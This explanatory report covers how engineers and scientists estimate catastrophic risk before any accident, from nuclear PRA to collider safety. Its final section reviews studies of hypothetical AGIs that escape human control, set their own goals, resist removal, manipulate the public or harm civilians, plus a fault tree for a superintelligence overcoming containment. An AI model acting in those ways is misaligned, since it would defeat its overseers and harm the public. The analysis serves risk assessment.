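Suppose two analysts start with estimates of a system's accident probability that differ by a factor of 50. After 100 trials without an accident, their estimates differ by a factor of two. After 10,000, they agree to within about 1%, and their starting beliefs hardly matter. With no trials, each estimate is still just the prior, and no calculation can bring the two closer because there is no data to put into it.

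A Beta(1,1) prior implies that an unused machine has a 50% chance of failing the first time, so it is a less modest choice than it looks for someone who knows nothing about the machine. Littlewood and Strigini use the same prior to judge a software development method that has succeeded every time so far. After four successes in four projects, the prior implies a one in six chance that the next project will fail.

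Different priors meant to represent ignorance also give different estimates. Beta(½,½), another popular choice, starts at 50% like Beta(1,1), but after ten clean trials it gives 4.5% rather than 8.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such priors can give conflicting results when an event has never happened. It recommends a prior that candidly reflects all the available information over one chosen to be cautious.

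The prior for a new aircraft with no accident record does not have to be arbitrary, because analysts can use plenty of other information, including the records of similar aircraft and of many of its parts.

In 2010, one researcher might have put the chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence at 50% and another at 1%, and no operating history could have shown either to be wrong, because no superintelligence had ever operated. For the same reason, the lack of accidents was not evidence of safety, nor was the lack of data evidence of danger. The two researchers could still argue about their reasons, such as whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist shutdown. They could also argue about whether failures of weaker AI systems should count as trials, which would depend on how similar those systems were to a superintelligence.

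### Learning more from a single event

Some organisations have seen only one serious event, or only a near miss. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, studied how such organisations learn. One strategy is to examine a single event in great detail and from many points of view. The investigators of the Washington collision did this, and many of the problems they found, such as the altimeter errors, had also existed on other days.

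The other strategy is to study events that did not quite happen, which lets an organisation learn from a sample smaller than one. It can examine near misses, in which an accident almost occurred, or it can invent a history and work out what would follow, as military planners do in a war game.

Both strategies depend heavily on interpretation, because the same near miss can alarm one manager and reassure another. March and colleagues caution that the methods they observed do not guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement about what happened. An imagined history can be especially misleading because the people who invent it also choose its outcome.

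### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more disciplined way to judge how close a near miss came to disaster. Its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which dates from 1979, reviews events at American nuclear plants and ranks them by how likely they were to damage the reactor core. For an event such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the probability that it would lead to core damage. For a fault that lasted a while, such as a broken backup generator, they calculate how much it raised the probability of core damage, and they count it as a precursor if the increase was at least one in a million.

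Many of the faults look mundane. The NRC lists several from 2024 that involved emergency diesel generators, which supply a plant with electricity if the grid fails. At the FitzPatrick plant in New York, a failed gasket caused one generator to leak oil.

An example with invented numbers shows how the scoring works. Suppose a plant has two such generators, and one of them is broken for three months. The core is damaged only if three other things also go wrong:

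- The grid fails during those months, with a probability of 1 in 100.
- The other generator fails to start, with a probability of 1 in 50.
- The crew cannot restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 10.

Multiplying these gives a probability of core damage of 1 in 50,000. If the broken generator had been working, it would also have had to fail, with a probability of 1 in 50, so the probability of core damage would have been 1 in 2.5 million. The fault therefore raised the probability by almost 1 in 50,000, about 20 times the threshold.

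In this example, only the generator failure happened, and every number came from a model of the rest of the sequence. If an analyst decided that the crew would fail only 1 time in 1,000, the score would fall by a factor of 100 and the fault would no longer count as a precursor, even though the event was the same. To calculate these scores, the NRC keeps a detailed model of each plant, which engineers build using fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment (explained in the next section). Its analysts can also draw on long records of how often grids and generators fail.

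Scoring events makes a thin record more useful, because an analyst can learn about the risk of a meltdown from a fault as minor as a bad gasket. The programme is still running, and the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026. Similar scoring might have helped the people who reviewed the flagged events around Washington's airport. They would have needed to estimate how often a helicopter flew too high and how often its crew mistook one set of lights for another.

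Early AI risk researchers could not have done the same for superintelligence. Suppose that in 2010 a simple program had found a way to get a high score in a game by cheating. Some researchers would have seen this as a small version of the failure they feared. To score the event, they would have needed the probability that a far more capable system would make the same kind of mistake, that nobody would notice, and that people would then be unable to stop it. They could have written down this sequence, but they had no comparable records from which to estimate the probabilities.

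### What survivors can find in their own past

Scientists estimate the risks of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars from how often they have happened before. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often the largest catastrophes happen, because nobody can find a catastrophe in their own record if it destroys all observers or prevents any from appearing. For example, people can find traces of earthquakes, plagues and wars in their history, but they could never discover that humanity went extinct 300 years ago.

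Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets. Half of them suffer an enormous volcanic eruption, which kills everyone on nine out of ten of those planets. That leaves 500 planets that had no eruption and 50 that survived one. If historians on these 550 planets pooled their records, they would find eruptions on 50 and might put the risk at 9%, although it was 50%. If the eruption always killed everyone, they would find no eruptions.

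The same reasoning would apply to a machine that could kill everyone. However dangerous such machines were, anyone alive to look at the record would find that none had caused extinction. A clean record would therefore seem weak evidence of safety, even after many trials. The effect does not hide smaller disasters, which leave survivors, so a long record with no serious accidents of any size would be more reassuring. People can also look for evidence outside their own history, for example by counting craters on the Moon, where an impact would not have killed them.

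Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that nobody could discover a past catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is itself evidence. Suppose eruptions always kill everyone, and people do not know whether 1% or 50% of planets have one. A planet's people have a 99% chance of surviving at the lower rate and a 50% chance at the higher one. Survivors should therefore favour the lower rate, by about two to one if they began with no preference, even though they could not have observed anything but a clean record.

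Someone who accepts the shadow can reply that with so many planets, there would be survivors at either rate. All of them would see a clean record, so seeing one should not change anybody's mind about the rate. Philosophers still disagree about whether people should treat their own existence as evidence or take it for granted. The answer made no difference for superintelligence in 2010, because nobody had built one. Humanity had not yet survived any trials, so its survival was no evidence about the risk.

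## How engineers assess a hazard before its first accident

A machine that has never run has no accident record, but its designers usually have drawings and a parts list, and they know the relevant physics and roughly who will operate it. Forward-looking hazard analysis uses this knowledge to work out how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers have practised it since at least the 1940s, so safety science studies possible accidents as well as past ones. Some of the methods need much more information than others.

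### A tank that has never burst

Suppose a firm is designing a chemical plant with a large tank. The liquid in the tank gives off heat, so the tank could burst if its cooling stopped. Two barriers protect it. An automatic shutdown closes the supply valve when a sensor registers too high a temperature, and a relief valve lets vapour out when the pressure gets too high. Nobody has built a tank of this design before, so it has no accident record.

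The firm's engineers could begin with *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). For each part, they list the ways it could fail and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the plant. The relief valve, for example, could stick shut and let pressure keep rising, or stick open and leak vapour into the yard. They usually judge how serious each effect is, how likely it is and whether anyone would notice in time. They record this in a long table and use it to decide what to strengthen, duplicate or inspect. They need a design and some knowledge of how valves and sensors fail, which comes from tests and other plants. FMEA's main weakness is that it usually considers one failure at a time, while this tank bursts only if several things go wrong together.

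A *fault tree* shows how failures can combine to cause an accident. Engineers start with the event they want to avoid, here a burst tank, and ask what would have to happen just before it. They ask the same about each answer until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. They join failures with an "and" gate if all of them must happen together, or an "or" gate if any one would be enough.

With invented numbers, the tree for the tank has three branches:

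- The cooling stops once in 100 years.
- The shutdown fails once in 100 demands. The sensor misses the heat 4 times in 1,000 and the supply valve sticks 6 times in 1,000. Either is enough, so the engineers add the two.
- The relief valve sticks shut once in 100 demands.

All three must happen for the tank to burst, so the engineers multiply:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Engineers expect the tank to burst about once in a million years. They calculated this rate entirely from data on parts already used elsewhere, without any data from burst tanks.

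An engineer can draw a fault tree without a past accident to work from. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, trace fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to military technology and the Apollo programme. Bell Laboratories devised fault trees in the early 1960s for the Minuteman nuclear missile, partly to study how somebody might launch one without authority, which nobody had ever done. Accidents did encourage the US Air Force to take such methods seriously, since several Atlas missiles blew up in their silos in those years.

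*Probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA) combines many fault trees with *event trees*. An event tree works forward from one mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next if each safety system works or fails. The analyst uses fault trees to estimate how often each system fails, then adds up the likelihoods of all the paths that end in disaster. Engineers can do this while the design is still on paper. EDF Energy's *Level 1 PSA* describes how the designers of the UK EPR, a nuclear reactor, used such studies to improve the reactor's systems.

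### Why independence matters so much

The calculation for the tank assumes that the barriers fail independently, which may be as wrong here as it was for the two pumps in a flood. Suppose that 10% of each barrier's failures have a cause that disables the other barrier as well, such as a residue from the liquid that clogs both valves. Each barrier still fails once in 100 demands, but 1 failure in 1,000 demands now comes from the shared cause and 9 in 1,000 come from causes of its own. Both barriers fail if the shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail separately:

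0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

Multiplying this by 0.01 for the loss of cooling gives about 1.1 in 100,000 a year, 11 times the earlier figure, even though none of the parts has become less reliable.

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the second barrier is just as dependable after the first has failed. Because of the shared cause, the chance that one barrier fails rises from 1% to about 11% when the other has failed. The shared cause accounts for more than 90% of the risk that both fail.

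Adding barriers does not help much if the same fault can disable all of them. With a third independent barrier, the tank would burst only once in 100 million years, but if the residue could clog all three, it would still burst about once in 100,000 years. The firm would do better to make the barriers different from one another. The 10% affects the risk estimate more than any other number in the calculation, and it is also the hardest to look up. Valve makers can test how often a valve sticks, but joint failures are rare and depend on how a particular plant uses its equipment.

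### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that a reactor accident could, at worst, cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on a poll of experts for the probability, which they put at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

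Fifteen years later, the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a study that would calculate the probability. About 60 people worked on it over three years, at a cost of about $4 million. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often known by its report number, WASH-1400. The team had to estimate the risk because they could not measure it. About 50 large plants were running in the United States, and in about 200 reactor-years none had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the rate of core melts was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor per year.

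The team used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents and fault trees to work out how often each safety system would fail. They had data on pumps, pipes and valves, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance workers. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, about 300 times lower than the lowest rate that the record alone could have ruled out. They put the uncertainty in the probabilities on their graphs of possible deaths at a factor of five either way.

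They also analyzed 140,000 combinations of possible radioactivity releases, weather records and census data. They concluded that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths would happen among 100 reactors about once in a million years, which is about as often as a meteorite would kill that many people.

Rasmussen's team explained why nobody could have done this kind of analysis in 1957. Engineers had poor methods for predicting failures and lacked information about the plants, since no commercial plant was running and designers had yet to settle many of the details. Engineers can draw a fault tree for a system that has never had an accident, but only if the system is specific enough for them to list its parts. In 2010 nobody had a design for a superintelligence, so an analyst could not have identified the component failures that go at the bottom of its fault tree.

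### The Lewis committee

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC, which had taken over reactor regulation, asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but found serious faults in how Rasmussen's team had used it. They could not tell whether the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years was too high or too low, but they were sure that the team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Rasmussen agreed.

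The panel blamed thin data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of failures with a shared cause, which had multiplied the tank's risk by 11. Some errors overstated the risk from reactors, and others understated it. For example, Rasmussen's team gave no credit to operators who improvise, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975. But the panel doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team had claimed.

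More basically, nobody can list every way for a complex system to fail. A real reactor has perhaps billions of possible sequences of events, so Lewis and colleagues regarded every method, including FMEA, as a way to pick out a manageable subset. An analyst can at most give good reasons to think that the missing sequences add little to the risk. Fault trees also represent some events badly. They treat a valve as either open or closed, although real valves can leak. Fires are even harder to represent, since some go out by themselves and others burn for hours.

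The panel did not reject expert judgement, which Rasmussen's team had used to fill gaps in the data. It pointed out that racetrack odds are only bettors' opinions, yet over many races they match the results remarkably well. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses a similar point to defend estimates of the risk from AI. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either, and people often have to act on experts' rough estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to listen to experts, but their numbers deserve less trust than racing odds, because gamblers see the result of every race and lose money when they are wrong, while someone estimating the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe gets no such feedback.

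In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Its chairman told Congress in a statement that the commission no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported wider use of PRA.

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed, and the leak continued for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission that investigated. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators cut back the flow because they thought the reactor had too much water, and about half the core melted.

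Rasmussen's team had not predicted this exact accident, but they had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of core melts. The NRC had concentrated on large pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the study's findings. Pigford, a member of the President's Commission, wrote in his separate comments, *Supplemental View*, that engineers had analysed and predicted an accident of this type. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, says that the accident destroyed a reactor but saved the report. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and the NRC gradually resumed it.

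A near miss had also given warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the leak after about 20 minutes. Nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island about the incident. Incident-driven learning and forward-looking analysis had therefore identified the same danger, and the people in charge had not acted on either.

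The accident counted against the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Large American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years by 1978, and if the estimate was right, the chance of a melt in that time was only about 1.5%. Either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low, and a single accident cannot settle which. Some experts, however, thought the estimate was too high. Science Applications, Inc. had worked on the original study, and its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high. It agreed with Lewis that the error bars were too small, and put the factor at 13.

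Some of the study's benefits did not depend on the total. The team found that the largest contributor to the risk of a melt in one type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow in only one direction. Plant owners had dealt with it by the time Lewis's panel reported. They could see that the valves were a weak point without knowing whether a melt would happen once in 2,000 years or once in 200,000.

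### Looking for bad control instead of broken parts

The operators at Three Mile Island turned an ordinary component failure, a stuck valve, into a disaster because they misunderstood what the reactor was doing. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems of this kind, in which people, software and machines control one another badly. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) presents lessons from Leveson's work, the first of which is that high reliability is not necessary for safety. It is also not sufficient, because a system can kill somebody even when every part does what its designers intended.

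Rismani and colleagues describe four steps in STPA. Someone could have applied them to Three Mile Island before the accident:

1. Decide which losses to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident under the worst conditions outside it. Here, one hazard is a hot core with too little water.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders and what information comes back. The operators control the pumps and valves, and instruments report the results. Above the operators are the company that owns the plant and the NRC.
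3. Look for unsafe control actions. A controller can fail to act, do something unsafe, act at the wrong time, or carry on for too long or too short a time. One unsafe action would be to cut back the emergency pumps while water is escaping.
4. Ask why a sensible controller might do that. An operator might believe that the relief valve had closed, because the light shows only the signal sent to it.

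The analyst would turn this into a requirement that the control room show the valve's actual position. None of the steps uses a failure rate, and the analyst could do them all from the plant's drawings and procedures. Hindsight makes the example look easier than it would have been in 1978, when an analyst would have had to pick out the light from hundreds of other instruments.

Past accidents shaped STPA. Leveson had studied the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of errors in its software. Rismani and colleagues explain that older methods treated accidents as chains of failures and human errors, so they were poor at finding the new hazards that came with software. Engineers can still use STPA on a new system that has had no accidents.

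STPA does not show how likely an accident is. A manager with 200 unsafe control actions and money to fix 20 will have to rank them some other way. Wildavsky's complaint that people can imagine far more dangers than will ever occur applies here too. Leveson thinks there may be better ways to understand risk than probabilities, and for software she has a good argument, because nobody has trustworthy failure rates for a new program. But people deciding whether to build the system will still want to know how dangerous it is.

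### Arguing that a system is safe

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with a main claim, such as that the chemical tank poses an acceptably small risk to people nearby. They divide it into smaller claims, for example that both barriers work, that nothing can disable both at once, and that the staff know what to do if the cooling stops. They support each claim with evidence such as test results, calculations, an FMEA, a fault tree or an STPA. Regulators can then accept the argument, reject it or ask for more evidence, such as proof that the residue cannot clog both of the tank's valves.

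In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators make a safety case for every platform, and British law has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s. A new platform needs a safety case before it starts work, so its operator cannot use the platform's own record as evidence, but can use the records of similar platforms and of the equipment on board.

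People who write a safety case usually work for those who want the system approved, so they may look only for evidence that it is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards. The Nimrod's long operating history had made the analysis worse, because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years was safe anyway.

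### When physics sets the limits

Scientists have sometimes assessed a possible catastrophe with no parts to list or operators to watch. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to keep the reaction going. Early calculations suggested this would not happen, and the first bomb test went ahead in July 1945. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb.

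They reasoned that the reaction would die out if the heated air lost energy faster than the reaction produced it. They compared the energy produced with the energy lost as radiation, assuming that nitrogen reacts very readily, which made ignition look easier than it probably was. The losses were larger at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air became hotter, and at the most extreme temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then planned could heat enough air to such a temperature, and another effect would have increased the losses. They concluded that a runaway reaction was unlikely, but still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

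Energy is conserved however the bomb works, so the physicists could cover a whole class of accidents with one comparison. The reactor study, by contrast, needed a list of everything that could go wrong.

Physicists made similar arguments about particle colliders, which smash particles together at very high speeds. Some people feared that a collider might produce a black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert all ordinary matter they touched into more strangelets. Reviewers replied that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon is still there. These natural collisions provided a long record for judging the risk of a collider that had no operating history.

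The cosmic-ray record did not match collider conditions exactly. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at great speed, while one made in a collider might move slowly enough to do damage. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, Dar and colleagues therefore considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space, which would produce slower strangelets. Any dangerous strangelets would have ended up in stars and destroyed them, so the researchers used the number of exploding stars to put the risk below two in a billion per year.

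Nobody had an argument of this kind for superintelligence in 2010. Nobody could show from the laws of physics that a very intelligent machine would lose control of its surroundings faster than it gained control, or point to natural superintelligences that had left other planets unharmed.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

In 1954, eight years after the laboratory's report on the atmosphere, Los Alamos scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. They were some of the world's best physicists and knew that lives were at stake, but they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients. That reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

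Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what mistakes like this mean for very small probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A be the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk that the report describes, multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, whatever the report claims:

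| Risk claimed in the report | Risk after allowing for a flawed argument |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | about 1 in 1 million |

With these numbers, the second term dominates once the claimed risk falls below one in a million, and claiming an even lower risk makes almost no difference to the total. The last row resembles a real claim. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva.

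An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The strangelet argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall. After the New York collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom objected that this argument ignored the anthropic shadow. They repaired the argument and found an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year. People who reject the anthropic shadow would presumably say the original argument didn't need this repair.

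The other number in the second term, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong, is much harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what it is. They instead calculate how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion, the total risk must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They think anyone who claims a figure that low should justify it. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or one in 10⁴⁰.

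If the claimed risk is 30%, an error might just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but a claim of one in a billion leaves almost no room for that. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Without any plausible mechanism, they say, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

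The formula matters a great deal to a developer who claims to have shown that the risk from superintelligence is negligible. Such a developer would need both a very low estimate and very strong reasons to believe the argument behind it. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can mostly ignore the formula, because a correction of one in a million would barely change that estimate.

A second, independent argument for the same conclusion can reduce the chance of error. In a 2008 paper, Giddings and Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. They argued that tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, black holes made by cosmic rays should have kept their electric charge and become trapped in the Earth or the Sun, yet both have survived. If that argument also fails, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's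 natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If three such arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But arguments can share a cause of failure, just as valves can. The same two physicists made all three arguments, using much of the same physics, so the chance that all three are wrong is probably higher.

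## Attempts to assess advanced AI before it was built

Since the mid-2010s, a few people have applied safety engineering methods to AI systems that nobody had built. Human factors researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland invented two such systems in enough detail to analyse them. Others drew a fault tree for superintelligence or placed it on the kind of risk chart that refineries use. More recently, some have applied STPA and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to the most capable AI now in use. All of them managed to follow the steps, but they had to rely on imagination or other people's opinions for much of what an engineer would normally take from drawings and failure records. They therefore may not have learned anything they did not already believe.

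### An AGI that runs the roads

In *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2023) imagined an AGI that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. They called it MILTON, short for Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network. The government owns it, and a team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors it. It controls driverless vehicles, electronic signs and surveillance systems, though some people still drive their own cars. Its goals are to make the roads safer, more efficient, cleaner and cheaper to run.

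The researchers needed this detail because an analyst cannot look for faults in an unspecified AGI. Two years earlier, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) had found only 16 peer-reviewed articles on the subject. Half were philosophical discussions, and only three described what the AGI would do.

They designed MILTON in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which jobs in today's road system an AGI could take over. In the other two, they mapped the system's purposes and the functions and equipment that would serve them, drawing on an existing model of who controls what on Australian roads. Six of them then met for two days and drew three networks, using a method that members of the team had developed and that analysts had already applied to air traffic control and submarine control rooms:

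- The task network has five broad tasks, such as monitoring the roads and managing public relations. Of the 20 possible links between them, the researchers drew 15, so trouble with one task would soon affect others.
- The social network has 33 agents, including MILTON, cyclists, police, insurers and social media.
- The information network has 41 kinds of information, such as traffic status, crash data and MILTON's own plans.

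Next, they worked out what information had to pass along each link. One analyst then "broke" the links by supposing, for each piece of information, that it never arrived. A second analyst checked the results, and the rest of the team reviewed them. For example, if MILTON does not pass crash data to vehicle manufacturers, the manufacturers cannot use it to design safer cars. If MILTON does not pass its plans to its human controllers, they will not know what it is about to do and may be unable to stop it.

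This gave 141 risks from the task network and 222 from the social network, or 363 in all. The researchers sorted them into categories, and one risk could belong to several:

| Category | Task links | Social links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | – | 26 | 26 |
| MILTON removes itself from human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
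| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Self-preservation | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Most of these are ordinary problems of a large transport system, such as unreported traffic jams. Removal from human control makes up about 6% of the list. In one such case, MILTON's managers fail to pass on its objectives, so it chooses its own and escapes their control to pursue them.

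The figure of 363 risks does not measure how dangerous MILTON would be. The researchers would have counted more risks if they had divided "hazards" into ice, fog and fallen trees. They also did not estimate how likely any risk was, and the total counts losing a motorist's complaint the same as losing a warning that MILTON is about to do something terrible.

### What went in and what came out

The researchers already expected that an AGI might escape control, which was one of the risk categories in their 2021 review, along with unsafe goals and human extinction. Salmon, Carden and Hancock wrote in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2021) that AGI could "either revolutionize or destroy humanity". *Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), which gathers a range of views on what human factors could contribute, reports broad agreement that AGI may be an existential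 threat.

The researchers also built this expectation into the analysis. Their information network includes "AGI plans", "AGI awareness", "imagination" and "threats from AGI". Once the network includes the controllers' need to know MILTON's plans, breaking that link is bound to produce a risk that they will not know them. The researchers present harm to MILTON's ability to learn and improve as a core finding, and they coded 362 of the 363 risks as hindering improvement in MILTON, the roads or both. But a method that takes information away from a learning machine was almost certain to produce that result.

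Drawing the map revealed issues that a philosopher thinking about AGI in general would probably have missed. One was public relations, which the researchers say earlier work on AGI risk had not identified. If the public stopped trusting MILTON, the government might remove it. Another was that MILTON would have no direct connection to cyclists, motorcyclists or pedestrians, so it would have to influence them through apps and social media. The researchers therefore considered how it might manipulate people, for example by campaigning to get human drivers off the road or persuading insurers to raise their premiums. They also suggest that it might one day recommend abolishing the road system because roads kill people, cost a lot and pollute.

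Even with no broken links, MILTON could receive all the information it needs and use it to remove human drivers because they cause crashes. The method finds failures of communication rather than the danger of a badly chosen goal. The MILTON team seem to have identified that danger by thinking about the map and by reading Bostrom, whom they cite.

The researchers acknowledge many of the study's limits. They left out cyberattacks and every link between agents other than MILTON, and they say they found only some of the possible risks. Nobody outside the team validated the networks or the risks. The researchers reply that they had to imagine a system because no AGI exists, that their team includes road safety specialists and people who developed the method, and that nobody is an expert on AGI road managers.

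This reply is only partly convincing. A second team could have analysed MILTON without seeing the first team's list. If the two lists were very different, the risks identified would seem to depend more on the analysts than on the method. If they were similar, that would be mildly encouraging, though the teams might have agreed only because they had read the same books.

### An AGI in a combat aircraft

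Much the same group also studied an imaginary uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI, in *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024). They used the broken-links method from the MILTON study and a second method, "broken nodes", in which analysts map a system's purpose, the values it should follow and its parts, then consider what would happen if each item failed.

The researchers found five categories of risk: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. Enfeeblement usually means that people lose abilities they have handed over to machines. The researchers thought that the armed forces' existing design processes could deal with most of the performance risks. But the goal alignment and superintelligence risks were new to conventional safety management.

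*Summoning the demon?* (Read, Salmon and colleagues, 2023) reported that the most critical risks arose when the AGI pursued its goals at the expense of other things the system should value, or became so intelligent that people could no longer manage it, rather than when it performed poorly. To take an invented example, an aircraft ordered to destroy a missile launcher might do so flawlessly but also kill everyone in the hospital next door.

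Breaking nodes is probably better than breaking links for finding this danger, because the map includes the system's values. An analyst has to consider what happens if the aircraft stops protecting civilians but still destroys targets, a possibility that a list of component failures would miss.

The finding was not new, though, since the same fear recurs throughout Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Salmon's *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, from an earlier stage of the project, stated it in almost the same words after using only the broken-nodes method. The other methods used later did not change the main conclusion. Either the conclusion is robust or the researchers believed it from the start, and it is hard to tell which without outside validation.

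The division between familiar and unfamiliar risks is more useful, because a defence ministry can use it to see where its existing procedures would fall short. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* proposes controls on AGI developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system, such as regulation, and describes a three-year project to design and test them.

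People can easily mistake an imagined failure for a real one. In 2023 a speaker at an aerospace summit described a simulated test in which an AI-enabled drone, having learned in training that destroying missile sites was the preferred option, attacked the human operator who kept calling off its strikes. Willison (2023) quotes the summit report and a later correction saying that the test was a thought experiment. The Sunshine Coast researchers always said that their systems were imaginary, but a figure like 363 looks like a measurement, and people may repeat it without that explanation.

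### A fault tree for superintelligence

Nobody has a parts list for a superintelligence, so Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built their fault tree from conditions in the published literature instead. They considered an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it can dominate the world. For it to cause a catastrophe, all six of these conditions must hold:

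1. It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent in this way.
2. People build one that can.
3. Containment fails, which includes any limits on its self-improvement.
4. People try and fail to give it safe goals, or do not try.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

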